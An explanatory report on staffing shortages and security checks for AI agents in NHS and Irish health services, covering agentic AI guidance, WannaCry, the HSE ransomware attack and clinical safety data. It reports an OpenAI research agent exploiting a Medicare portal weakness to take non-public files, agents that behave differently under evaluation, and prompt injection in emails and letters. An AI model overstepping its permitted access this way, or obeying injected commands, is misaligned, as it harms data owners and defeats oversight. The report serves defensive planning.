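# How staffing shortages shape security scrutiny when health systems adopt AI agents

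## What has to be checked before a health service uses an AI agent, and who does it

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that is given a goal and access to other systems and then chooses and carries out the steps itself. In a hospital it might read referral letters, open patients' records and book appointments, which clerks, secretaries and clinicians otherwise do. Because an agent acts inside other systems, it needs security scrutiny, which means somebody has to establish what it can reach, what it may do, how an attacker could misuse it and who is watching it, both before it starts and for as long as it runs.

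Health services that are short of staff and money have strong reasons to want AI agents and few people to check them. These shortages may lead them to deploy AI with less scrutiny than better-staffed institutions do, but they can also slow adoption or shift the checking to suppliers and national bodies. There is still little direct evidence about which of these happens with agents.

### Three shortages and four results

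A lack of doctors, nurses and clerks raises the demand for automation. The British government's ten-year plan for the National Health Service (NHS) rests partly on the hope that AI will help. According to *Plug us back in*, Ryan's article for the health managers' union MiP, the plan promises that AI will relieve staff shortages, reduce burnout and save six pounds for every pound invested. A lack of IT, security and assurance staff limits how much checking can be done, because these staff set up accounts, read logs and write risk assessments. A lack of money makes the promised savings more attractive and leaves less to spend on the staff and outside testers who would examine the product.

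Some of the checks need a clinician, so the clinical shortage also limits how much checking gets done. A hospital without enough doctors wants the tool more but can spare fewer doctors to assess it. Tom Micklewright, a GP who leads digital work for the integrated care board (ICB) in Cheshire and Merseyside, one of the regional bodies that plan and fund NHS services in England, told Ryan that he could not help make AI safe "in a lunch break" and called it "a lengthy bit of work".

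The staff time, skill and money that a single hospital or practice has for checks is its local capacity. Where that capacity falls short of what a new tool demands, four things can happen:

- The institution skips the review, or part of it, and uses the tool anyway.
- It delays adoption until somebody has time for the review.
- It does not adopt the tool.
- It relies on the vendor's word that the tool is safe and secure.

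When a tool is in daily use but there are few records of any checks, it can be hard to tell from outside whether nobody checked it or somebody read the vendor's documents and believed them. Even when an institution delays adoption, its staff can use tools that it has never checked or authorised. Ryan mentions GP trainees who were using ChatGPT to look up medical queries and summarise consultations. That was a chatbot, not an agent, but it shows how an organisation can be slow to adopt AI and still be exposed to it.

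### How an agent differs from a booking system and a chatbot

In an outpatient department that uses ordinary booking software, for example, a clerk reads each GP's referral letter, looks up the patient and picks a slot. The software has only the functions its makers wrote, so a tester can check them one at a time. A chatbot can summarise the letter, but the clerk still reads the summary and makes the booking, and may catch a mistake. An agent reads the letter, opens the record to look for earlier results, selects a clinic and a level of urgency, books the slot and writes to the patient, so its mistakes go straight into the clinic's diary.

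Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom distinguish agents from generative AI in much the same way. Their joint guidance, published on 1 May 2026, appears in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) and in Australia on the Australian Signals Directorate's website. It describes generative AI as producing text or images for a person to use. An agent combines a generative AI model with tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process, so that it can act without a person stepping in. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task.

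AI agents are harder to test than conventional software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may take different actions in response to identical instructions, and that some agents change their behaviour during an evaluation. A successful trial in March is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in June than it would be for a booking program, and the scrutiny has to continue for as long as the agent runs. A short-staffed hospital can spare someone for a few weeks to do a one-off review more easily than it can permanently commit part of someone's job to checking the agent.

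The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, the first half of that advice rules out the referral agent, because it cannot do its job without opening health records.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote the joint guidance, has since published interim advice that takes a more graded approach. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Under the interim advice, an organisation first asks how much autonomy the task needs and how much risk it will accept, then picks controls to match. A trust could read this as permission to use a referral agent under tight control. ICAEW, the chartered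 accountants' institute, says the intended readers include public sector bodies and organisations of every size, so the advice covers hospitals and GP practices.

### The checks on the agent itself

Both documents give advice on what an organisation should check when it deploys an agent, but neither contains measurements of what hospitals actually check.

Some of the work comes before any technical control. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to write down what is inside and outside the agent's scope, including "red lines" it must not cross, and to think through how its instructions, tools and network connections could lead to harm. The department has to decide early whether the referral agent books appointments or only proposes them. It also has to decide whether it needs an agent at all, because the five countries'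 agencies advise organisations to consider simpler ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

The agent also needs its own identity. If a busy department lets it log in with a clerk's account, the logs will list every record it opens under the clerk's name, and nobody can later tell which of them opened it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keep a register of their agents, and refuse access to any agent not on it. This is tedious work for an IT team, and sharing a login is an obvious way to avoid it.

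Permissions determine how much damage an error or an attack can do. Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The referral agent would need to read the referral inbox and the relevant parts of a patient's record, and to write to certain clinics' diaries. It would not need to change prescriptions or export lists of patients. The agencies describe an imagined procurement agent that an organisation, to save trouble, gives broad access to finance, email and contracts. The organisation reviews that access only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's rights, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

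Both documents therefore favour passwords and keys that expire quickly. The NCSC also advises organisations to run every agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which other systems the agent can contact. The sandbox should block network connections by default and allow only those the task needs. To follow this advice, a hospital has to find out whether its record system can grant such narrow rights.

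A referral letter is also untrusted input. An agent's language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it may treat part of the material as an instruction. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. In one example from the joint guidance, an attacker hides commands in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malicious software. Attackers could also hide commands in letters, attachments and web forms sent to a hospital from outside. Filters and input checks help, but the agencies say only that they can "partially mitigate" such risks. The NCSC warns against relying on careful prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. Security therefore depends heavily on permissions, because an agent that cannot export records will not do so, whatever instructions a letter contains.

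Monitoring an agent's logs takes continuing staff time. According to Turner, the NCSC expects organisations to be able to examine an agent's actions both in near real time and afterwards, using the agent's own transcripts together with access logs and network traffic, and to protect those logs against alteration. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that the logs are often very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes them hard to analyse. Automated alerts can help, but a person still has to respond to them. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to begin with experiments during office hours, when more people are around to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. Under that approach, a hospital that hoped an agent would cover the hours it cannot staff would have to wait before using it in those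 hours.

The NCSC distinguishes three levels of human involvement: a person approves each action before it happens, monitors the agent and intervenes when something looks wrong, or takes no part. Under the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. In the outpatient department, a routine booking is easy to reverse. Rejecting a referral, or marking a suspected cancer as routine, may do harm before anyone notices, so a clinician should approve those steps. Each approval takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. A department short of clerks will feel pressure to loosen this control, and may do so without deciding to, as staff begin to approve whatever appears on the screen.

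Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the agent immediately. The NCSC notes that staff may need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as end the program. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises the centre's advice from May to decide in advance who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can shut it down. The NCSC says an organisation that cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions is not ready to deploy it. In a small trust, one person may have all five responsibilities, which could leave them uncovered when that person is off work.

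### The Medicare statistics incident

An incident in Australia in June 2026 illustrates the advice on monitoring. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had set an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline, the agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the national health insurance scheme Medicare, operates this public portal. The agent had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government health body. At the portal it found a weakness and retrieved both public and non-public files.

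The episode is some evidence of how long people can take to notice what an agent has done. It is not evidence about how health services vet the agents they adopt, because this agent came from outside and no Australian health body had bought or approved it.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the incident, the company emailed Services Australia's address for public security tips. Staff saw the email the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, and by 15 September they had confirmed that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

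The harm seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He also said the system had not been compromised in any way. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, which described the model reading internal program files and creating a small test file on the server. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI later apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's official inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the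 government's incident procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed to recognise an event of this kind.

Ax Sharma of the firm Manifold Security told Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, that organisations deploying agents internally should assume they cannot see in real time what those agents are doing unless they monitor them continuously. His reason was that even a laboratory as well funded as OpenAI had been unable to do so. Security firms have an interest in saying this, but the dates support him. Services Australia has a security operations centre that is staffed around the clock, yet it began its investigation because of an email. In *Former NHS Scotland tech boss questions whether 'our institutions are ready'*, O'Sullivan (2026) quotes Deryck Mitchelson, a former technology chief of NHS Scotland who also now works for a security company. Mitchelson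 asked health organisations that have given AI access to patient data what boundaries they had set, and whether those boundaries "are actually enforced".

### The NHS paperwork and who fills it in

In England, individual NHS trusts decide whether to use an AI tool. Trusts are public organisations that run hospitals or mental health, community or ambulance services. In a written answer to parliament in January, the health minister Zubir Ahmed confirmed that trusts have autonomy over such technologies and should evaluate and review the impact of AI in their own settings (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). Most of the formal process for making that decision consists of five assessments.

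| Assessment | What it covers | Who completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | A checklist for buying a digital product: safety, data protection, security and interoperability with other systems | The supplier provides the answers and evidence; the buyer reviews them |
| Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT) | A yearly self-assessment of an organisation's security | NHS organisations and their suppliers, each for itself |
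| DCB0129 | The clinical safety of a health IT product as its maker designs and builds it | The maker |
| DCB0160 | The clinical safety of the same product where staff will use it | The organisation that deploys it |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | The risks of a high-risk use of personal data, and how the organisation will reduce them | The organisation responsible for the data, usually the trust or practice |

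DCB0129 and DCB0160 are mandatory standards, though compliance is far from complete. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in this kind of risk assessment, to oversee the work. For the referral agent, the maker's officer would consider how the software might misread an urgent letter as a routine one. The trust's officer would consider what such a mistake would lead to in that hospital, given its clinic codes, waiting lists and staffing. The DPIA would cover which parts of the record the agent reads, where that information goes and how long it stays in the logs.

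All five assessments originated before hospitals could buy AI agents, and they cover only part of the agencies' list of checks. The DSPT describes an organisation as a whole, so a good result reveals little about one agent's permissions. The two clinical safety standards concern harm to patients, so a trust could complete DCB0160 carefully and still let the agent run on a clerk's login. DTAC does address the security of a particular product, but it does so at purchase and relies largely on the supplier's evidence. The cyber agencies worry most about decisions made later, when someone in the trust's IT department connects the agent to live systems and chooses what it may access.

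It is reasonable for the English arrangements to rely partly on what suppliers say about their products. A supplier knows how it built the product, and it would make little sense for every trust to work that out again. Problems arise when the supplier completes its half of the checks but nobody completes the other half.

### The people available to do it

The vacancy rate for digital and security posts would be the obvious measure of local capacity in the NHS. Calculating it requires reliable estimates of how many people the service has in these posts and how many it needs. Pritesh Mistry, who researches digital technology at the King's Fund, a health think tank, doubts that the NHS has those estimates. He told Ryan that it "hasn't done a good job of understanding how big the [digital] workforce is".

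Ryan instead cites opinion from inside the service. In a survey of NHS digital leaders that the network Digital Health published in December 2025, 96% said that workforce pressures were holding back progress, and almost two-thirds felt unprepared to deliver the digital commitments in the ten-year plan. The agreement on workforce pressures is nearly unanimous, but it comes from managers who would benefit from larger teams and is reported by a union that represents health managers. The figures also concern digital work in general, with no separate figure for security.

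The same leaders ranked preparing for AI as their lowest priority. Karl Grundy, the chief executive of Digital Health, explained that some organisations are still introducing electronic patient records, and an AI system has little to work on without them. This looks much more like delay than a rush to deploy without review.

Redundancies have since made things worse. Ryan reports that only one ICB in England still has a chief digital officer, and that the regional support units that helped GP practices with technology are also closing. Under the national plan, trusts and regional teams will take over digital leadership from the ICBs. Micklewright says the boards have been told to give up their digital work but can find nobody to take it on. A trust can still turn to its own IT department, but a GP practice that loses its regional support may have nobody to ask.

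Felix Peckitt, who works on data architecture at a London ICB and sits on the union's national committee, expects understaffing to make the NHS more dependent on vendors. He predicts that teams with too few staff will fail to deliver, that this will be used as a reason to outsource, and that the NHS will eventually lack the expertise to be an "intelligent customer". His colleagues are losing their jobs as he makes this prediction, and Ryan gives no example of a trust that has reached that point. Mistry, by contrast, names Alder Hey, Leeds Teaching Hospitals and Great Ormond Street as organisations that invested in their own digital staff and can do more with technology as a result, though he describes his evidence as qualitative. If that pattern holds for agents, the hospitals that adopt them first will tend to be the ones with the most people to check them.

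## WannaCry in the NHS in 2017 and the attack on Ireland's health service in 2021

Hospitals have little experience with AI agents, but they have run ordinary software for decades, and two large attacks left a detailed public record of how well they maintained it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted a third of England's NHS trusts. In May 2021, another attack led Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, to switch off all its IT systems. Both attacks used ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them.

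Both cases involved conventional software rather than AI. They show how health services maintained and monitored systems they already used, but reveal little about how anyone had reviewed the security of those systems before buying them.

### From the 2014 letter to the kill switch

The fullest account of WannaCry is *Investigation* (2018) by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for parliament. In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office wrote to trusts about Windows XP, an old operating system that Microsoft was ending support for. They offered temporary security help until April 2015 and told trusts to have "robust plans" for moving to newer software by then. In July 2016 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers, and the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient data, warned the Department that an attack could cut clinicians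 off from patients' records. The Department had work under way but did not publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

The more specific warnings date from the spring of 2017. On 14 March Microsoft released a security update, or patch, for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's shared IT nationally, sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install it. In *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018), William Smart, then chief information officer for health and social care in England, dates the second alert to 25 April, a day after BT had passed on intelligence of a specific threat. Trusts had eight weeks to install the patch before the attack if they acted on the first alert, and about two if they waited for the second.

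Trusts began to report problems late in the morning of Friday 12 May. At Southport and Ormskirk, a trust in north-west England, it started when four people rang the IT helpdesk at about 11.30 to report a strange message on their screens (Adams, Connor and Whittaker, 2019, *Protecting our digital medicine infrastructure*). WannaCry could copy itself from one computer to another without anybody opening an attachment. According to Smart, it probably got in through file-sharing connections that organisations had left open to the internet. It also spread over N3, the private broadband network that connected every NHS site in England.

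NHS Digital alerted the Department just after 1 pm, when four trusts had reported attacks. By 4 pm the number had reached 16, and NHS England, the body that oversees the service nationally, declared a major incident. WannaCry tried to contact a particular web domain before locking a computer. That evening a security researcher made the domain respond, which acted as a "kill switch" and stopped the program from locking more machines.

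WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but not infection. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time, and others relied on data or systems shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices, about 8% of the total, and eight other organisations. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

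In October 2017, the National Audit Office reported that WannaCry had affected 81 NHS trusts and infected 37 of them, including 27 acute hospital trusts. Four trusts disputed their classification, and the office's April 2018 report revised the figures to 80 affected and 34 infected, including 25 acute trusts. Smart's review, published between the two reports, gives the revised totals but the original number of acute trusts. All the counts rely largely on self-reporting by organisations, so the true numbers may be higher.

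NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. It estimated the full number at 19,494 by adding follow-up appointments at their normal rate, and it did not count cancellations in general practice. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital activity records and found about 13,500 extra outpatient cancellations at the infected trusts and 6% fewer admissions per day. They valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. They found no rise in emergency department deaths, but they call deaths a crude measure of harm.

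National bodies know of no NHS organisation that paid the ransom. Ghafur and colleagues cite the Department's estimate that WannaCry cost £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million for IT support during the attack, and £73 million afterwards to restore data and systems. If that is roughly right, the later IT work cost far more than the care that hospitals failed to deliver during the week.

### The 88 inspections

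Before the attack, NHS Digital offered trusts voluntary on-site cyber security inspections. By 12 May it had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed.

NHS Digital could not make a trust act on the results. Two regulators could order trusts to improve, the Care Quality Commission and NHS Improvement, which oversaw trusts' performance, but neither was mainly concerned with IT. Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, told a House of Commons hearing on the attack that before WannaCry the results had stayed between his organisation and the trust (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). The regulators therefore did not have them.

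The alerts had a similar weakness, because the Department had no formal way to find out whether trusts had installed the patch. Shaw told the committee that until recently NHS Digital had not even had a full list of the chief information officers and security leads it should write to. According to HEFMA's *Lessons learned from WannaCry*, a summary for hospital estates managers, the committee concluded that the Department had relied too heavily on organisations' own assessments of their preparedness. NHS Digital also found that trusts tended to overestimate their readiness. Today's DSPT still relies on self-assessment.

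NHS Digital tested 88 trusts against Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed security standard, and all 88 failed. Shaw called the standard "quite a high bar" for organisations with such complicated systems. By the hearing in February 2018, NHS Digital had inspected 200 trusts, and every one had failed. Some had failed only on patching, while others needed a great deal of work. Because every trust failed, the overall result doesn't show which were in the worst condition.

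The National Audit Office also reports that, according to NHS Digital's own review, organisations whose security was already fairly mature mostly followed the advice, while vulnerable trusts did not act on it. NHS Digital attributed the inaction to a poor understanding of the risk rather than neglect. A staff shortage would produce the same pattern, because a trust needs someone with the time and knowledge to act on an inspector's findings. The published account has no staffing figures for either group, so it cannot show which explanation is better.

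### Windows 7, Windows XP and the firewalls

Most of the devices WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and which more than 90% of NHS devices used. Old software on computers that hospitals could not afford to replace therefore does not explain most of the infections. Much of the concern before the attack had been about Windows XP, but Smart told the Public Accounts Committee that "this was not an attack on Windows XP". Only about 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran XP on the day of the attack, down from between 15% and 18% at the end of 2015.

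Microsoft issued a patch for ordinary Windows XP machines only after the attack, so until then a trust had to replace them or isolate them from its network. A trust could have protected its Windows 7 computers without new equipment by applying the patch that NHS Digital had been asking it to install since March.

Firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network, offered a second form of protection. Both Smart and the National Audit Office concluded that a trust could have kept WannaCry out by managing its outward-facing firewalls properly, even if it had patched nothing. A few changes at the edge of the network would have protected thousands of computers behind it, including those running XP.

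The layout of a trust's network also affected how far the worm could spread once inside. A network that is well divided into separate zones can confine an infection to one part of a hospital, but some trusts had not divided theirs. Smart told the committee that in those trusts everything was connected to everything else.

XP did cause trouble in medical equipment. Some MRI scanners and blood analysers had it built in, and the manufacturers controlled the software, so hospital staff could not update it. NHS England identified 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total, and hospitals disconnected others to protect them. NHS England and NHS Digital told the auditors that manufacturers' support was often poor. A trust could still isolate a machine it could not update, but staff might then have to carry results by hand.

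Accounts differ on how much patching trusts had done. Smart's review states that none of the 80 affected organisations had applied the patch. Southport and Ormskirk was one of the 34 infected trusts, yet Adams and colleagues, two of whom worked for the trust or its IT service, write that it had patched more than 1,500 desktop computers in the weeks before the attack. They say WannaCry infected only 0.6% of the trust's hardware, and they credit both the patch and the decision to shut everything down within 45 minutes. The National Audit Office says only that every infected organisation had some unpatched or unsupported systems, which could include a trust that had patched most of its computers. The shutdown also stopped Southport and Ormskirk's patient notes, catering and finance systems, and the trust took about a week to bring its systems back.

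Shaw told the committee that more than two-thirds of trusts had patched. The figure is rough at best, because the Department had no formal means of checking before 12 May. It also closely matches the share of trusts that escaped disruption.

### Whether poorer trusts were more likely to be infected

If a shortage of money or staff determined which trusts WannaCry infected, the infected trusts should have had lower IT spending, fewer IT staff or less developed digital systems than the others. The National Audit Office, Smart, and Ghafur and colleagues do not compare the two groups on these measures.

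Ghafur and colleagues come closest in method, because they compared infected with uninfected trusts day by day from April to June 2017. However, they were measuring the damage, through admissions, emergency attendances and cancellations. Their statistical model also gives each hospital its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between hospitals, such as their budgets, from the comparison. They say that healthcare has chronically underinvested in protection against attacks, and Smart refers to "historic underinvestment in network security". Both remarks are about the whole sector, so they cannot explain why WannaCry infected one trust and not another.

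The National Audit Office compared the infected trusts with the organisations that escaped infection on leadership and size. The Care Quality Commission had rated four of the 34 infected trusts (12%) inadequate for leadership, against 7% of the uninfected organisations. The auditors saw no clear relationship, and four trusts are too few to support one. The inspectors also had not assessed cyber security when they gave those ratings.

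The difference in size was clearer. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust, and 12 were in the largest quarter. That means WannaCry infected about one in five trusts in that quarter and one in eight of the rest. Some trusts told the auditors that it was hard to combine IT systems after a merger or to run many versions of Windows at once. WannaCry also spread through file sharing, so it could reach more machines on a large Windows network. Large trusts usually have larger IT departments, but they may have no more IT staff per computer, and nobody published that ratio.

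Timing also affected which trusts were infected. Twenty-nine of the infected trusts were in the North or the Midlands and East of England. NHS England believes the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher activated the kill switch, and does not think security was worse there. Some uninfected trusts were therefore probably just as vulnerable, but the worm had not reached them by the time the kill switch was active. Another 21 trusts had devices that contacted WannaCry's domain but were not locked. Some of those devices may have caught the worm after the kill switch had made it harmless, and others may have contacted the domain as part of routine security work.

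Shortages of money and staff may well have made the whole service easier to attack, but they cannot by themselves explain which trusts WannaCry infected. NHS Digital had inspected 200 trusts by February 2018 and failed them all. Whatever their differences in budget and staffing, none had enough of either to meet the standard. Yet at least 166 of them escaped infection, even if the 200 included every infected trust.

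Senior officials preferred to explain the difference between trusts by their leadership. Chris Wormald, the Department's most senior civil servant, told the Public Accounts Committee that the less affected trusts seemed to be those whose boards took an interest in security and built it into their decisions. This was his impression, and the leadership ratings give it little support. Smart worried more about trusts that had escaped the attack and might see that as proof of their own good work.

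The matter would be hard to settle now, because a proper study would need each trust's security spending, IT staff numbers, share of machines with the patch and the hour the worm first reached it. In 2017 the national bodies had only limited information about what computers and anti-virus software trusts had.

### What it takes to install a patch

Trusts had not installed the available patch for Windows 7. Patching a hospital's computers takes staff, downtime and, in places, new equipment, so the failure was not necessarily simple carelessness.

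More than half of local NHS organisations told Smart's review that they had not patched systems when required because they worried the downtime would affect clinical services. Smart, who had been chief information officer at the Royal Free, a London trust with more than 10,000 devices, told the Public Accounts Committee that an update can have unexpected effects on clinical software, so a hospital has to weigh the security risk of waiting against the risk to patients of updating. The Open University says in its teaching material on the attack that many trusts faced with that choice would accept the security risk.

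This is partly a staffing problem, because somebody has to test the update on the hospital's own systems, agree a time with each department, install it and deal with whatever stops working. Many GP surgeries had no arrangement for remote updates, so an engineer had to visit. But downtime would still be a problem for a hospital with plenty of engineers, because a ward that is always full has no quiet time when it can do without its records system. Smart recommended that each organisation give an executive director the authority to order regular maintenance, in consultation with its senior doctors and IT leaders.

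A trust with nobody free to review a new product can avoid its risks by delaying the purchase, but a system already in use keeps running, and stays at risk, when nobody is free to patch it. Similarly, if a hospital postponed a review of an AI agent's permissions after launch, the agent would still be working in the hospital's records every day.

Trusts also needed money for equipment. After 190 on-site assessments, Smart reported that most trusts needed capital investment, for example to upgrade firewalls, divide their networks, replace devices and automate patching. NHS Providers' *We need capital investment to deal with threat of cyber attack* (2017) made the same case on behalf of trusts. Wormald, whose department would have had to provide much of the money, told the committee that the problem could not be solved "by throwing money at it" and stressed leadership and culture. Because NHS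 Providers and Wormald both had an interest in what they said, the assessments are better evidence. They support the trusts on firewalls and old equipment, but they do not show that a trust needed new money to install the Windows 7 patch. Smart also notes that every review of the attack found that good IT management could have dealt with the weaknesses WannaCry exploited.

NHS Digital, the national body, was also short of specialists. Shaw said that it had about 18 to 20 people with deep technical skills in security, and that it had lost staff because private firms could double their salaries. UKAuthority's *Public Accounts Committee report highlights shortcomings of NHS* lists a national shortage of skilled cyber security staff among the failings the committee identified. Seven years later the committee still made a similar point about the public sector in general, according to Digital Health's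 *‘Lessons can be learned’ from DHSC cyber progress, says PAC*. National bodies gained new security services and powers after WannaCry, but they recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the trusts.

During the attack, staff made up for some of the shortage by working through the weekend and, in some cases, cancelling leave. NHS Digital sent 54 people to hospitals. Smart's review recommended that local organisations have enough permanent IT staff and arrange to share them with neighbouring organisations in an emergency, but it gave no figure for how many would be enough.

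### The attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) was more centralised than the NHS. The HSE and the organisations it funds employed more than 130,000 people, and its IT covered about 4,000 locations, 54 acute hospitals and over 70,000 devices. Its board commissioned an independent review of the attack from the consultancy PwC. The resulting report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), shows that the attackers were inside the HSE's systems for eight weeks before using the Conti ransomware to lock them.

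| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March | The attacker sends an HSE employee an email with a malicious Excel file attached |
| 18 March | The employee opens the file, which infects a workstation |
| 7 May | The attacker breaks into the HSE's servers for the first time |
| 8 to 12 May | The attacker breaks into seven hospitals |
| 10 May | One hospital finds malicious activity on one of its servers |
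| 12 May | Another hospital alerts the office of the HSE's chief information officer |
| 13 May | The HSE's antivirus supplier emails its security team about threats that nobody has dealt with |
| 13 May | A hospital and the Department of Health block attacks on their own networks |
| 14 May, 1 am | The attacker runs the ransomware |

*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, says Beaumont Hospital raised the alarm on 12 May. According to PwC, the hospital that sent that alert also blocked the attack on its own network the next day.

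PwC found that the HSE missed chances to stop the ransomware because none of the detections led it to declare a security incident or open an investigation. The attacker used fairly well-known techniques, and PwC thought a more sophisticated attacker could have done much greater harm.

The HSE shut down its entire network after receiving the first reports of encrypted systems at 2.50 am. Staff across the country lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, and many went back to pen and paper. The Stack, a technology news site, cites the review as saying that the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's IT and that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

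The government refused to pay a ransom, but on 20 May the attackers posted a key that unlocked the files anyway. The HSE had still decrypted only about 47% of its servers by 14 June and did not finish until 21 September. PwC believed that recovery without the key would probably have taken considerably longer and that the HSE would have lost data permanently, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

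Figures for the cost are less firm. In December 2021 the Irish Sun forecast that the attack would cost Ireland's health service €100 million as it replaced 30,000 devices and caught up with cancelled appointments (reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange, 2021). This newspaper forecast is a rough indication of scale.

### What the Irish review adds on staffing

English trusts had failed to install an update, whereas the HSE failed to act on warnings from detection tools and hospitals. Working out whether an alert about one server is a false alarm or part of a larger attack takes skilled people with time to investigate. The Stack lists under-resourced information security managers among PwC's findings. That finding is more direct evidence of a shortage in security work than anything in the published accounts of the infected English trusts.

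PwC also found that the HSE had no chief information security officer and no "single responsible owner for cybersecurity" at senior executive or management level. More analysts might have recognised the attack sooner, but they would still have needed someone with the authority to disconnect servers that hospitals were using, perhaps on incomplete evidence. The HSE had plenty of senior managers and had given none of them responsibility for cybersecurity. A lack of money may have contributed, but this was also an organisational problem that a well-funded health service could have.

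The HSE had no documented plan for recovering from ransomware on this scale. PwC says the response teams initially could not focus on the most urgent work because nobody had listed in advance which clinical systems to restore first. Drawing up such a list takes time from clinicians and IT staff in a normal week, when it is easy to put off. The HSE brought in outside specialists and the Defence Forces to help with the response.

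The hospital and the government department that blocked the attack responded within a day or so, but PwC's summary of events does not compare their security staffing with that of the hospitals the attacker entered. The Irish case has the same limitation as WannaCry because it documents weak security and a shortage of resources in one organisation, without a comparison that would show how much the shortage contributed.

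Ireland's experience also suggests that a large central organisation does not always have the capacity that individual hospitals lack. Six of the seven hospitals that the attacker entered were voluntary hospitals, which are legally separate from the HSE. The attack started on an HSE workstation and reached them from there, so their safety depended partly on how closely the HSE watched its own network.

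The nearest equivalent to these warnings for an AI agent would be an alert that it had opened records outside its task. The NCSC's advice to assign responsibility for an agent in advance addresses the gap that PwC found at the HSE. A hospital can name the responsible people in a few minutes, but this helps only if those people have time to read the alerts and the authority to stop a system that a busy department relies on.

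## Clinical safety checks across NHS organisations in England

In early 2025, researchers asked every NHS trust and ICB in England how many digital tools it used, how many of them had the required safety assessments, and how much time its clinical safety officers had. This provided figures on both staffing and the quality of checks, which the published inquiries into WannaCry and the Irish attack did not compare. A tool could be anything from a patient record system to an app, and the results do not separate AI or agents from ordinary software. The assessments also concern harm to patients, which only partly overlaps with security.

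### The freedom of information requests

English public bodies must by law answer requests for information they hold, with some exemptions. Oskrochi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, relied on this law because no national body collects the figures. They sent requests to 239 organisations in February and March 2025 and accepted replies until June.

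The researchers asked how many tools were in use and how many had safety case reports. Such a report summarises the hazards an officer has identified and how the maker or the hospital has dealt with them. They called a tool fully assured if the organisation had both the maker's report, under DCB0129, and its own, under DCB0160.

In all, 204 organisations (85%) replied and 35 did not. Of those that replied, 178 said how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747. Thirty-six organisations at first claimed an exemption, but 13 of these gave some or all of the figures after the researchers challenged them. In the end, 25 organisations replied without giving any numbers.

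Fewer organisations could say how many of their tools had the reports. The rates of full assurance come from 147 organisations with 9,292 tools in total. In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools were fully assured. Thirteen organisations reported full assurance for every tool, and 16 reported no assessment for any tool.

| Type of organisation | Median number of tools | Median share fully assured, per organisation | Share of all tools fully assured | Share of all tools with neither report |
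|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, mental health and community trusts | 49 | 24.5% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Ambulance trusts | 13 | 26.4% | 30.8% | 53.8% |
| ICBs | 3 | 43.2% | 39.8% | 15.6% |
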